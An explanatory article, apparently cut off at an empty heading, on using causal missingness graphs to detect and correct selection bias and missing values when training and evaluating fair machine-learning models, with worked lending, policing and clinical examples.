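# Using causal models to correct selection bias and missing values in training data for fairer models

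## Missing values, selected samples and how fairness is measured

Machine learning models now help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release on bail. They learn patterns from records of earlier cases that link what an institution knew about people to what later happened to them, and apply those patterns to new people. The records nearly always have gaps, which are often related to race, sex, income or the institution's own past decisions. A model trained on these records can therefore serve some groups worse than others, and a fairness check on the same records may not reveal it. In a line of research that took shape in statistics and computer science during the 2010s, researchers draw a causal diagram of why values or people are missing from the data. They use the diagram to work out which facts about the whole population can still be determined from the remaining data, then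 correct the data or the model as far as those facts allow.

### Two gaps in one lending file

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its *target population* is everyone on whom it will use the model, here all applicants. Each applicant has features X (income, job, credit history), a *sensitive attribute* A such as race or sex, and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the person repays. The sensitive attribute defines the groups whose treatment the bank wants to compare. The model turns X, and sometimes A, into a prediction Ŷ, where Ŷ = 1 means that the bank should lend.

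The bank's file of past loans lacks the incomes of some applicants, who left that box blank, and it leaves out everyone the bank refused. To record which values are missing, statisticians add a *missingness indicator* R for each incomplete column, equal to 1 where the value is missing and 0 where it is observed. To record who is included, they add a *selection indicator* S, equal to 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. *Selection bias* is the distortion that arises when the chance of S = 1 depends on a person's characteristics. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the German credit data, a public data set popular in fairness research, also covers only people who got their loans and records whether they paid them back.

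Banks differ in how much data they keep about rejected applicants. Some keep the application and lack only the outcome, since nobody can observe whether an applicant would have repaid a loan the bank never made. Researchers call this *selective labels*. Other banks keep nothing, so the applicant's whole row is missing from the data, which Goel and colleagues treat as the harder case.

The same defects also occur outside lending. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, list arrest records drawn disproportionately from heavily patrolled areas, child-welfare tools trained only on reports that caseworkers chose to pursue, and bail scores trained only on defendants whom judges released.

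### Why a value is missing

How much damage a blank does depends on why it is blank. The statistician Donald Rubin sorted the possible reasons into three categories in 1976, and his scheme is still the standard one. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2024), in *Still More Shades of Null*, write the categories as conditions on the probability of R given the full data X, of which X_obs is the observed part. Each can involve a disadvantaged group that does not answer a question:

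- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(R | X) = P(R). Some women leave the income box blank because they overlook it, and men overlook it just as often, at every level of income. If women left it blank more often than men, the data would no longer be MCAR.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs). Women who suspect wage discrimination withhold their salary more often than men do. The file records sex, and among women those who answer earn no more and no less than those who don't.
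- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(R | X) ≠ P(R | X_obs). Applicants with a disability skip the disability question more often than other applicants, and nothing else in the file accounts for it. Whether the answer is missing depends on the answer.

"Missing at random" is a misleading name, because in the second case the blanks are random only among people of the same sex. The category also depends on what the file contains. If the bank does not record sex, and women both earn less and withhold their incomes more often, the same behaviour makes the data MNAR, because the cause of the blanks is now outside the data and is related to the missing incomes.

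Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, restate the three categories so that an analyst can read them from a diagram. In their example, a school records age, gender and obesity, and some pupils do not report their weight. If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, nothing in the diagram points to the missingness indicator R, and the data are MCAR. If teenagers of a certain age rebel and refuse to answer, an arrow runs to R from age, which the school knows for everyone, and the data are MAR. If obese pupils are too embarrassed to answer, the arrow runs from obesity to R, and the data are MNAR. Once an analyst has drawn the diagram, classifying the data is mechanical, but it is hard to know which diagram is right because the table of data looks much the same in all three cases.

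*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels, such as the unknown repayment outcomes of applicants a bank refused, as a special case of missing data, and as MAR if the past decisions depended only on recorded characteristics. Kallus and Zhou think this assumption is reasonable for a lender that decided from the application form alone. They note that it fails if applicants turn the bank down for better offers elsewhere and those offers go mostly to creditworthy people. It also fails if a loan officer reacted to something in the interview that was relevant to repayment but not recorded.

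### Three measures of group fairness

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the field two of its three most common measures and criticised the third. For two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, the measures are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The bank approves the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). Among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group. This share is the *true positive rate*.
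- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for both y = 1 and y = 0. The true positive rates match, and so do the *false positive rates*, the shares approved among people who would default.

Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. A bank can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one with Ŷ = Y for everybody. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both allow the perfect predictor, but they require Y, which the bank lacks for the people it refused.

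All three measures depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ in some set of people, so a true positive rate depends on the population as well as the model. Hardt and colleagues assume that the analyst has labelled samples from the population that matters. The bank has labelled samples from S = 1, so it can compute P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A, S = 1). Whether this equals the rate in the population that matters is a question about independence, which causal graphs can help answer.

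### Causal graphs and d-separation

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) define a cause practically, as something that changes an outcome when it is perturbed. Missing arrows matter as much as those present, because leaving one out is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Data alone cannot prove such claims, which have to come from knowledge of the setting.

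A path in the graph is any sequence of connected nodes, whichever way the arrows point. At each node in the middle of a path, the arrows can meet in one of three ways.

In a *chain*, A → B → C, A affects C through B. For example, schooling affects a person's job, and the job affects repayment, so schooling and repayment are correlated. Among people with the same job, this path no longer produces a correlation.

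In a *fork*, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. In Bashir and colleagues' example, people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease because wealth and education affect both. Among people of equal social position, bookshelf ownership does not help predict gum disease.

In a *collider*, A → B ← C, the causes A and C are uncorrelated, but holding their common effect B fixed makes them correlated. For example, poor plaque control and a faulty immune response can each cause gum disease. Among patients who have the disease, those with very clean teeth are much more likely to have a faulty immune response, because something must have caused the disease. Neither cause affects the other, and the correlation exists only among the patients the dentist selected.

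*D-separation* combines these facts into one rule. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither it nor any of its descendants (variables further down the arrows) is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent when the set is held fixed. If some path stays open, they are normally correlated, unless two influences cancel exactly.

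Goel and colleagues apply the rule to the bank. In their lending graph, the features X affect repayment Y, the past loan decision S and, because the model uses them as inputs, the prediction Ŷ. Among people with the same Y and A, Ŷ is not independent of S, because the path Ŷ ← X → S is a fork at X and holding Y and A fixed does not block it. So the error rates that the bank computes for each group from its own file are not the error rates among all applicants, and collecting more data of the same kind will not bring them closer. This problem would not arise if the file held fewer women than men but chance alone decided which women were included. S would then depend only on A, every path from S to the other variables would go through A, and the error rates within each group would be right, though noisier for women.

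Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, warns that the designers of these graphs meant them for checking whether a hidden common cause distorts an estimated effect, and calls other uses, including the study of selection, "off-label". The warning is useful against false confidence, but the rule still applies to S and R once they are nodes in the graph, because it is a general statement about independence.

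### How selection ties unrelated things together

A data set that contains only people with S = 1 holds S fixed. If S is a collider, its causes become correlated in the data. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Health workers got frequent tests because of their risk, and severely ill people got tests because they were in hospital. Among people with test results, health workers were therefore much less likely than others to be severely ill, so working in health care looked like it protected against severe disease.

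The same thing can happen at the bank. For example, it might have 400 applicants, half in group 0 and half in group 1. Steady jobs are equally common in both groups. People with a steady job repay 90% of the time, and the others repay 60% of the time. The bank used to approve everyone in group 0 but only people with a steady job in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
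| Applicants with a steady job | 100 | 100 |
| Approved in the past | 200 | 100 |
| Approved, with a steady job | 100 | 100 |
| Repayment rate, all applicants | 75% | 75% |
| Repayment rate, people in the file | 75% | 90% |

Group and job are unrelated among applicants, but both affect S, so they are strongly related in the file. This makes group 1 look like the better borrowers.

Now the bank tests a new model that approves exactly the people with a steady job. Among all applicants, 150 people in each group would repay and 90 of them have a steady job, so the true positive rate is 60% in both groups and the model satisfies equal opportunity. In the file, the rate is still 60% for group 0 but 100% for group 1, because everyone from group 1 in the file has a steady job. Suppose the bank closes this gap by approving only a random 60% of group 1's applicants with steady jobs. The rates in the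 file are then equal, but the change harms group 1, which the old policy had already held back. Among all applicants, its true positive rate drops to 54 out of 150, or 36%, against 60% for group 0.

Kallus and Zhou proved that this pattern is general. Under conditions that essentially mean past screening was harsher on the creditworthy members of one group, a model adjusted for equal opportunity on the screened data disadvantages that group in the target population. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, adjusting on approved loans set a higher cut-off score for the disadvantaged group than adjusting on the full data did, for every cut-off applied to the advantaged group.

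### Nine people and a police file

A selected sample can also make an unfair model look flawless. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu and Sabri, 2022) shows this with a made-up population of nine people, six of whom are in a police file. The model predicts whether each person is at high risk of future crime. A "positive" prediction here means high risk, so it is unfavourable, unlike in the lending example.

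| Crime type | Age | Race | ZIP code | In file (S) | True risk (Y) | Prediction (Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arson | Young | Black | 90043 | 1 | High | High |
| Homicide | Young | Black | 90043 | 1 | High | High |
| Theft | Old | Black | 90043 | 1 | Low | Low |
| Robbery | Young | Black | 90043 | 1 | High | High |
| Car break-in | Old | White | 90026 | 0 | High | Low |
| Assault | Old | White | 90026 | 1 | Low | Low |
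| Theft | Young | White | 90026 | 0 | Low | High |
| Assault | Young | Black | 90026 | 0 | Low | High |
| Armed robbery | Old | White | 90026 | 1 | High | High |

The classifier predicts high risk for anyone who is young or committed armed robbery, and low risk for everyone else. It makes no errors on the six people in the file, so it satisfies equalized odds with respect to race among them, but it misclassifies all three people who are not in the file.

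| | Black, in file | White, in file | Black, all | White, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 3/3 | 1/1 | 3/3 | 1/2 |
| False positive rate | 0/1 | 0/1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the full population, the classifier flags every high-risk Black person but only half of the high-risk white people, so it violates equalized odds even though it doesn't use race. Its false positive rates are the same for both groups. Equal opportunity would therefore still hold if "low risk" were counted as the positive outcome, as Hardt and colleagues' focus on the favourable outcome would suggest. It is worth checking which outcome a paper calls positive.

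The problem is that the file includes all four people from ZIP code 90043 but only two of the five from 90026. Among all nine people, age is only weakly related to risk, since three of the five young people and two of the four old people are high-risk. In the file, all three young people are high-risk but only one of the three old people is, and the classifier has learned that difference. A rule based on crime type alone could have classified all nine people correctly. But the age rule does just as well on the six people in the file, so a developer using only the file would have no reason to prefer the crime-type rule.

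Zhu and Sabri also draw a causal graph for a policing example in which the outcome is drug use. Race affects social and cultural traits, which affect whether the police record someone (S). ZIP code also affects S, through patrols, and affects drug use through income, education and work. In this example, race and drug use are independent in the population but correlated in the police data, because both are linked to causes of S. The rest of the paper derives bounds on a model's unfairness in the target population when the analyst has only part of the information needed for the correction.

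The example of nine invented people shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is. Kallus and Zhou looked for it in real records from Stop, Question and Frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who is carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group among those stopped. When they reweighted the data to resemble the city's population, the same model targeted 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanics and 20% of white Hispanics. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they rest on the assumption that, within a precinct and racial group, people whom the police stopped resemble everyone else in the remaining features, even though those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion.

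Goel and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained existing fairness algorithms on data with missing rows. They constrained one algorithm to satisfy demographic parity on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The difference between groups was about 2 percentage points in training and about 27 points in the opposite direction in testing.

If a lender checks its current policy using only the people that policy accepted, the measured gap in equal opportunity is always zero, however unfair the policy (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*). Everyone in that sample who can repay got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in each group. Valdrighi and colleagues also prove that, for their two other measures, a gap of zero among the accepted does not imply a gap of zero in the population. Demographic parity avoids this problem if the lender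 has kept the applications it refused, because approval rates can be calculated without Y. Goel and colleagues show that a naive estimate of demographic parity also goes wrong if the lender has discarded those applications.

So neither passing nor failing a fairness test on a selected sample establishes whether a model is fair in the population. The bank's steady-job model, for example, failed the test without being unfair in the population.

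### An accurate picture of an unjust world

Suppose the bank could fill in every missing income correctly and learn how every refused applicant would have fared. Its data would then describe its applicants accurately, but the situation it describes may still be objectionable. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish *statistical bias*, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from *societal bias*, a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should be. They use income as an example. If employers pay women less, a bank's income figures will reflect that gap even if they are representative and accurate for every applicant, and a model that relies on them may carry the gap over into lending.

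Methods that correct for missing values and selection address statistical bias. When they work, they recover, for example, women's actual incomes, including their lower wages. Whether a loan decision may depend on those incomes is a separate moral and legal question. Other methods remove discrimination from the data, but they deliberately make the data differ from the world as it is, so they need a different justification.

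In practice the two kinds of bias reinforce each other. Heavier policing of people of colour is a social injustice, and it also makes arrests a skewed measure of crime, which is a statistical error. The choice of target population also matters. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the process by which people become loan applicants can include discrimination before they apply. If a bank defines its target population as everyone who applies, a model could pass every test on a perfectly repaired data set, and those tests would still not cover people who were discouraged from applying.

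## Drawing a causal graph of how the data were collected

Before the bank can correct its file, it has to write down why some incomes are blank and why some applicants are absent. It does this in a *missingness graph*, a causal graph that also contains the indicators R and S and whatever affects them. Mohan and Pearl set out the notation for blank values, and much the same steps work for absent people:

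1. Write down the target population and list the variables, including relevant ones that are not in the file.
2. Draw the arrows among these variables as if nothing were missing.
3. Give each incomplete column its own indicator R. Ask what makes that column blank, and draw an arrow into R from each answer.
4. Ask what had to happen for a row to get into the file. Add S, and draw an arrow into it from everything that made a difference.
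5. For each pair of nodes, including R and S, ask whether something unrecorded affects both. If so, add it to the graph.

Mohan and Pearl also distinguish the true value of an incomplete column from its recorded value. If I is an applicant's true income, the recorded income I* equals I where R = 0 and is blank where R = 1. By convention, no arrow runs from R to I, because leaving a box blank does not change what a person earns.

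The distinction between I and I* matters because people who handle a form can react only to what is on it. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) gives an example about patients' smoking and bronchitis. The arrow into the bronchitis indicator starts at recorded smoking if doctors order a bronchitis test after reading in the notes that a patient smokes, but at true smoking if smokers are more likely to get tested whatever the notes contain.

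### The lending graph, arrow by arrow

Suppose the bank's applicants differ in sex (A), job (J) and income (I), and the bank keeps data only on those it approved. In interviews, loan officers also heard whether an applicant had family who could help with repayments. Nobody wrote this down, so we add it to the graph as an unrecorded variable U.

| Step | Arrow | Reason | How the bank could know |
|---|---|---|---|
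| 2 | A → I | Employers pay women less | Wage statistics |
| 2 | J → I | Steady jobs pay better | Wage statistics |
| 2 | J → Y and I → Y | Both make repayment easier | Experience with past loans |
| 3 | A → R | Women who suspect wage discrimination withhold their income | Conversations with applicants |
| 4 | J → S | The credit policy favours steady jobs | The written policy |
| 4 | I* → S | Officers read the income on the form and turn down many incomplete forms | The policy and the officers |
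| 5 | U → S and U → Y | Family help impresses officers and prevents defaults | The officers |

Women leave the income box blank more often, and officers turn down incomplete forms, so an applicant's sex affects approval through the path A → R → I* → S in the graph, even if officers never consider it.

The path S ← U → Y is a fork, and no variable in the file blocks it. Among applicants with the same job and recorded income, those the bank approved would therefore repay more often than those it refused. U also distorts what a model learns about income. S is a collider on the path I* → S ← U, so income and family help become correlated among approved people. An approved applicant with a low income probably had family who could help, so low-income people look safer in the file than they are among all applicants.

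If the bank keeps the applications it refused, the analyst replaces S with an indicator of whether Y is missing, and the same arrows point into it.

### Where the arrows come from

Some of the information needed to draw the graph is in documents. The blank application form shows which questions were optional, which came last and which only some people had to answer. Credit policies and scoring rules show what was supposed to decide approval, but only the staff know how often they overrode the rules and why.

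For the reasons people do not answer, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, offer a checklist with three main headings:

- Attrition: someone starts a questionnaire and gives up, so later questions are blank more often than earlier ones.
- Missing by design: a question does not apply to everyone, or the designers put it only to a random subset of people.
- Item non-response: a person skips a question or gives an unusable answer, or somebody loses the answer during processing.

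Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then match these to known causes of unfairness, and find the closest links for questions that apply only to some people, skipped questions and unusable answers. Groups may understand the same question differently, and people may hold back a fact because they expect a truthful answer to count against them. An applicant can also leave a box blank to end up in the favourable class. These are reasons to consider an arrow into R from the sensitive attribute, and another from the hidden value itself.

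Often nobody can reconstruct what happened when the data were collected. In the Adult data, a census extract widely used in fairness research, type of employer and occupation are both missing for about 6% of people. That suggests a shared cause, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues can only guess that it was item non-response.

Experts also disagree about which arrows belong in a graph. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease that researchers assembled from the separate opinions of five specialists. The individual graphs differed substantially, and the final one kept only arrows that at least two specialists had drawn. A bank could also question its loan officers separately, but it would do better to keep a list of the disputed arrows than to delete them, because deleting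 an arrow claims that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

### Which assumptions the data can test

An analyst might assume that, once sex is held fixed, income does not affect whether people report it. Testing this would require comparing the incomes of people who answered with the incomes of people who did not, which are missing. Mohan and Pearl prove that no data can refute an assumption of this type, in which a variable is independent of its own missingness indicator. They also give two graphs that fit exactly the same data but require different calculations. Under one, the analyst has to average over a second variable to get the right distribution, while under the other the distribution of the observed values is already correct. So no algorithm can choose the correct method from the data alone.

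Assumptions that involve two incomplete columns are easier to check. Suppose the form also has a box for savings, some people leave it blank, and the bank believes that both columns are missing at random (MAR) given sex. Then among women who reported their income, those who left savings blank should earn about as much as those who filled it in. If, in a large sample, the first group averages $22,000 and the second $30,000, the data are not MAR. Mohan and Pearl suggest that the analyst then consider an arrow from income to the indicator of whether savings is missing. Similar averages would not prove MAR, since income could still affect whether people report their income.

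Mohan and Pearl's version of MAR, which a graph expresses as independence between variables, can be tested whenever at least two columns are incomplete. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that MAR cannot be tested, a common view that is true of Rubin's original definition.

Nabi and Bhattacharya found a group of testable assumptions that Mohan and Pearl's criterion misses. Suppose a clinic believes that whether it recorded a patient's smoking is unrelated to whether the patient has bronchitis. It knows about bronchitis only for patients it tested, and its choice of whom to test depended on the smoking record. Having been tested is therefore a collider, so a correlation between the two among tested patients alone does not refute the clinic's belief.

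In a hypothetical dataset of 400 patients, smoking status is recorded for 200 and missing for the other 200. Half the patients in each group smoke, and bronchitis affects 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers.

| | Patients | Tested | Bronchitis among tested | Weight | Weighted bronchitis cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded smokers | 100 | 80 | 32 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Recorded non-smokers | 100 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
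| Smoking unrecorded | 200 | 100 | 25 | 2 | 50 |

Among tested patients, 34% of those with a smoking record have bronchitis, compared with 25% of those without one. This difference appears to contradict the clinic's assumption, but the clinic tested 80% of recorded smokers and only 20% of recorded non-smokers. If it weights each tested patient by 1/p, where p is the chance of a test given the smoking record, it gets 50 cases per 200 patients in both groups, which is consistent with the assumption. If the weighted rates had differed, the data would have refuted the graph.

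Nabi and Bhattacharya also discuss graphs that fit any data. In one, whether a value is missing from a column may depend on every other column but never on the column's own values. A good fit is therefore no evidence that such a graph is true.

Selection is harder to test than blank values, because people with S = 0 have no row in the file. The bank can test its arrows into S only with data on people outside the file, such as old applications or a census.

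### Learning the graph from incomplete data

*Causal discovery* algorithms estimate a graph from the data. The best-known is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link whenever it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. It then orients the remaining links where possible, mainly by identifying colliders. Several graphs can imply the same independences, so some links usually stay undirected.

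When data are incomplete, the simplest approach is to run each test on the rows that have all the values it needs. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Missing Data* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that, under the assumptions below and with enough data, this approach never loses a true link but can add false ones. Suppose that family wealth and years in a job are unrelated, but both affect the value of a person's home, and that people with expensive homes tend to skip the question about wealth. The rows that include wealth then come mostly from people with cheaper homes, among whom wealth and years in the job are correlated, so PC would keep a false link between the two.

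Tu and colleagues' algorithm, *missing-value PC* (MVPC), repairs this in five steps:

1. Run the link-removing part of PC on the available rows.
2. Test which variables affect each missingness indicator.
3. Mark the links that might be false, meaning those whose two ends share a neighbour or an indicator.
4. Test the marked links again on corrected data.
5. Work out the directions as PC does.

To correct the example, MVPC uses the complete rows to fit a model that predicts wealth and years in the job from home value. It then draws home values at random from the whole file, including those of people who skipped the wealth question, predicts the other two values from them, and adds the prediction errors saved from the complete rows. These artificial rows have the right mix of home values, so the false correlation disappears. Where this method does not apply, MVPC reweights the rows.

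On simulated data with 20 and 50 variables, MVPC came close to the accuracy PC achieves when the same number of values are missing purely by chance. Tu and colleagues also applied it to a study of Achilles tendon injuries in which about 70% of entries were missing. Through an added variable, they made whether one outcome was missing depend on both the outcome itself and the operation time. The simple approach linked operation time to recovery, and MVPC removed the link.

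MVPC needs strong assumptions. No hidden variable may affect two others, selection must not have affected which records are in the file, and no variable may affect its own missingness. The data must also contain no coincidental independences, and no missingness indicator may fully determine another. The bank's file violates the first two assumptions because of U and S, so MVPC cannot draw the lending graph. It is better suited to data such as a random survey of applicants with some blank answers.

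Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Identification of Causal Structure in the Presence of Missing Data* (2023) allows a weak form of self-caused missingness, if each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. *PAIR-CI* (Robinson and Lall, 2026) examines the common practice of filling in missing values before testing. When data were MNAR, existing tests of this type found a nonexistent dependence 28–45% of the time, though they were set to do so only 5% of the time. The paper's own test compares two predictive models that get the same filled-in values. One also gets the real candidate variable and the other a shuffled copy, so errors in the filled-in values largely cancel out. Its overall false positive rate was at most 3.6%. With 20% of values missing and nonlinear relationships, it made 18% fewer errors than MVPC on a 37-variable network and 11% fewer on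 a 56-variable one. MVPC was still the best method when relationships were linear.

### Using a graph with parts unknown

A developer may not need the whole graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) trains fair models using a graph whose nodes are groups of variables, such as "medical results" or "education". The user chooses the groups, and an algorithm infers the links between them, leaving the direction of some unknown. The arrows between variables within each group can also remain unknown.

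The method targets *interventional fairness*, which refers to what would happen if somebody could set a person's sensitive attribute. It also uses *admissible features* K, the variables through which the sensitive attribute is judged to be allowed to influence a decision. Chikahara's example is hiring for physically demanding work, where scores on a strength test are admissible. A model is fair in this sense if, for any two values a and a′ and any k,

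P(Ŷ | do(A = a), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ | do(A = a′), do(K = k)),

where "do" means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. To estimate these probabilities from data, the analyst has to adjust for the right variables, and which ones are right depends on the undirected links. Chikahara's algorithm lists the possible groups of direct causes of A, builds a set of adjustment variables for each and measures the model's unfairness under every set. Training then minimises prediction error plus a penalty for the largest of these values. If one of the sets is right, the true unfairness is no larger than the penalised one, apart from estimation error.

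Chikahara tested the method on simulated data with 15 to 45 variables and on the public data sets Adult, German credit and OULAD, which covers students at the Open University. Accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| | Adult | German credit | OULAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, no fairness constraint | 0.874 | 0.762 | 0.697 |
| AUC, Chikahara's method | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.660 |
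| Unfairness, no constraint | 0.030 | 0.173 | 0.061 |
| Unfairness, best competing method | 0.015 | 0.082 | 0.003 |
| Unfairness, Chikahara's method | 0.014 | 0.065 | 0.001 |

The method clearly improves on competing methods on German credit but only negligibly on Adult, where results varied by about 0.01 between runs. The unfairness figures also depend on detailed graphs from earlier papers, which Chikahara had to assume were correct. In simulations, where the true graph is known, the method had the lowest average unfairness of the practical methods on linear data, but its results again varied widely.

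The method works even when the direction of some arrows is uncertain, but it assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones. It learns the graph and the unfairness penalty from the training rows, so the bank would have to address selection first, which requires knowing which variables have arrows into S.

### Graphs proposed by language models

Developers can also ask a language model which variables cause which. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on about 2.5 million such questions and checked the answers against six published graphs. The models proposed far too many arrows. The share wrongly accepted as direct causes was 36.0% for reversed arrows, 40.0% for indirect influences and 28.2% for other pairs with no arrow in the published graph. In over 80% of the mistakes about reversed and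 indirect links, the model's stated confidence was 80% or more. Keeping only the arrows that a larger model proposed under at least four of five wordings of the question removed 44.7% of the arrows, but the share that were correct rose only from 25% to 33%.

Language models can do well on famous causal graphs because they have memorised them. Srivastava and colleagues scored graphs by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. A method using only a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, a small textbook graph about lung disease, and 0.54 on the newer Alzheimer's graph. Combining the model's suggestions with PC raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), the small model gpt-5-nano reproduced Asia almost perfectly from memory but could not reproduce the other networks. However,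 *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical tests, found no sign that its results were due to memorised graphs.

The best models of late 2026 may make fewer mistakes than the ones Kumar and colleagues tested, which are much weaker and have at most 72 billion parameters. But even a stronger model cannot infer from column names why one bank's officers turned people down. Language models are more useful for turning a written account into a causal graph. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 extracted graphs from clean written descriptions with an F1 above 0.85, though smaller models did much worse. A bank could use a model this way on its interview notes and have the officers check the graph.

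### Common errors

Drawing an arrow backwards can make a collider look like part of a chain. Suppose the bank knows about family help only from notes in its files, and the analyst assumes that officers wrote favourable notes after approving a loan. The analyst draws S → U, when in fact family help influenced the approval. In the mistaken graph, I* → S → U is a chain, and looking only at approved people blocks it. In the true graph, S is a collider, and looking only at approved people opens the path. The analyst would conclude that selection had removed a correlation that it had created. Timing usually settles the direction, so it helps to note when each value arose. Income at the time of application can affect approval, but income a year later may partly result from the loan.

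Analysts also leave out causes of selection, usually ones that nobody recorded. Without U, the lending graph would imply that approval depended only on the job and the form, and the bank would treat the refused applicants' outcomes as MAR. Analysts who rely on the written policy are prone to this mistake, because it describes how officers were supposed to decide. Asking officers about recent cases when they departed from it is a better way to find the missing arrows.

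Finally, a single indicator can combine several mechanisms. To appear in the bank's file, a person had to apply, get approval and accept the offer. Discouragement affects whether people apply, the officer affects whether they are approved, and competing lenders affect whether they accept. With one S for all three steps, it is easy to forget a cause. The bank also has different information about each step. It may have kept refused applications, but it has no data on people who never applied. Using three indicators in sequence, each with its own arrows, keeps the steps separate. Blank boxes can also have several causes. A missing figure for a spouse's income may mean that the applicant refused to answer, that a clerk lost the page or that the applicant is single. In the last case there is no value to estimate, and the analyst should code it as "not applicable" before drawing any arrow into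 R.

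## Working out what can be recovered from the data

Once the bank has a graph, it can check whether its file has enough information to work out a particular fact about all applicants, such as how many have high incomes or how often people with steady jobs repay. A quantity is *recoverable* if the bank can compute it without bias from the available data, given enough data and a correct graph. Mohan and Pearl also require *positivity*, meaning that every relevant combination of values must sometimes appear in full. For example, if no applicant over 60 ever reports an income, the bank can't tell from its data what applicants over 60 earn.

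You can prove that a quantity is not recoverable by finding two populations that fit the same graph and produce exactly the same data but differ in that quantity. No method can distinguish the two populations from that data, however many rows there are. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) build this test into their definition of recoverability in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*.

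Whether a quantity can be recovered depends on both the quantity and the causal graph, so the bank may be able to use a file to compute repayment rates by income but not the distribution of incomes.

### The basic derivation

In the lending graph, women leave the income box blank more often than men, and nothing else affects whether it is blank. Income I is therefore independent of its missingness indicator R among people of the same sex A. If the bank has the forms of all applicants, it can recover the joint distribution of income and sex in three steps:

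1. P(I, A) = P(I | A) P(A)
2. P(I, A) = P(I | A, R = 0) P(A)
3. P(I, A) = P(I* | A, R = 0) P(A)

The first line is true of any two variables. The second uses the independence from the graph, and the third replaces true income with recorded income I*, which equals true income when R = 0. The bank can calculate every term in the last line from its data. Applicants who left the box blank still contribute to P(A).

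The derivation fails if the bank kept only the forms of people it approved. Officers read the recorded income when they decide, so approval S is a descendant of I*, which is a collider on the path I → I* ← R. Restricting the data to approved people opens that path. Applicants who reported an income were approved partly because it was high, while those who left it blank were approved for other reasons, so the reported incomes can no longer be used to estimate the missing ones without bias.

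### Two graphs that require different calculations

Mohan and Pearl give a pair of graphs that are impossible to tell apart using any data. In a lending example, X is income, which some applicants do not report, and Y is home ownership, which the bank knows for everyone.

| | Applicants | Reported their income | Reported a high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 200 | 150 | 120 |
| Renters | 200 | 50 | 20 |

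In the first graph, income affects home ownership, and ownership affects reporting, perhaps because homeowners have their income papers to hand from the mortgage. Then X is independent of R once Y is held fixed, and

P(X) = Σ_y P(X | y, R = 0) P(y).

Among those who reported, 80% of homeowners and 40% of renters have high incomes. Half of all applicants are homeowners, so the share with high incomes is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60%.

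In the second graph, careful people are more likely both to own a home and to complete forms, and carefulness has nothing to do with income. Nobody recorded it. Home ownership is now a collider between income and carefulness, so income is independent of R as long as the analyst does *not* hold ownership fixed. The formula is simply

P(X) = P(X | R = 0),

which gives 140 out of 200, or 70%.

The graphs also differ in what else the bank can recover, so the bank cannot tell from the data alone whether a quantity is recoverable. Under the first graph, it can work out the joint distribution of income and ownership, in which 80% of homeowners have high incomes. Under the second, it knows that 140 of the 200 people who left the box blank have high incomes and that 50 of the 200 own homes, but not how many are in both groups. The share of homeowners with high incomes could then be anywhere from 60%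 to 85%.

### Recovery when data are missing not at random

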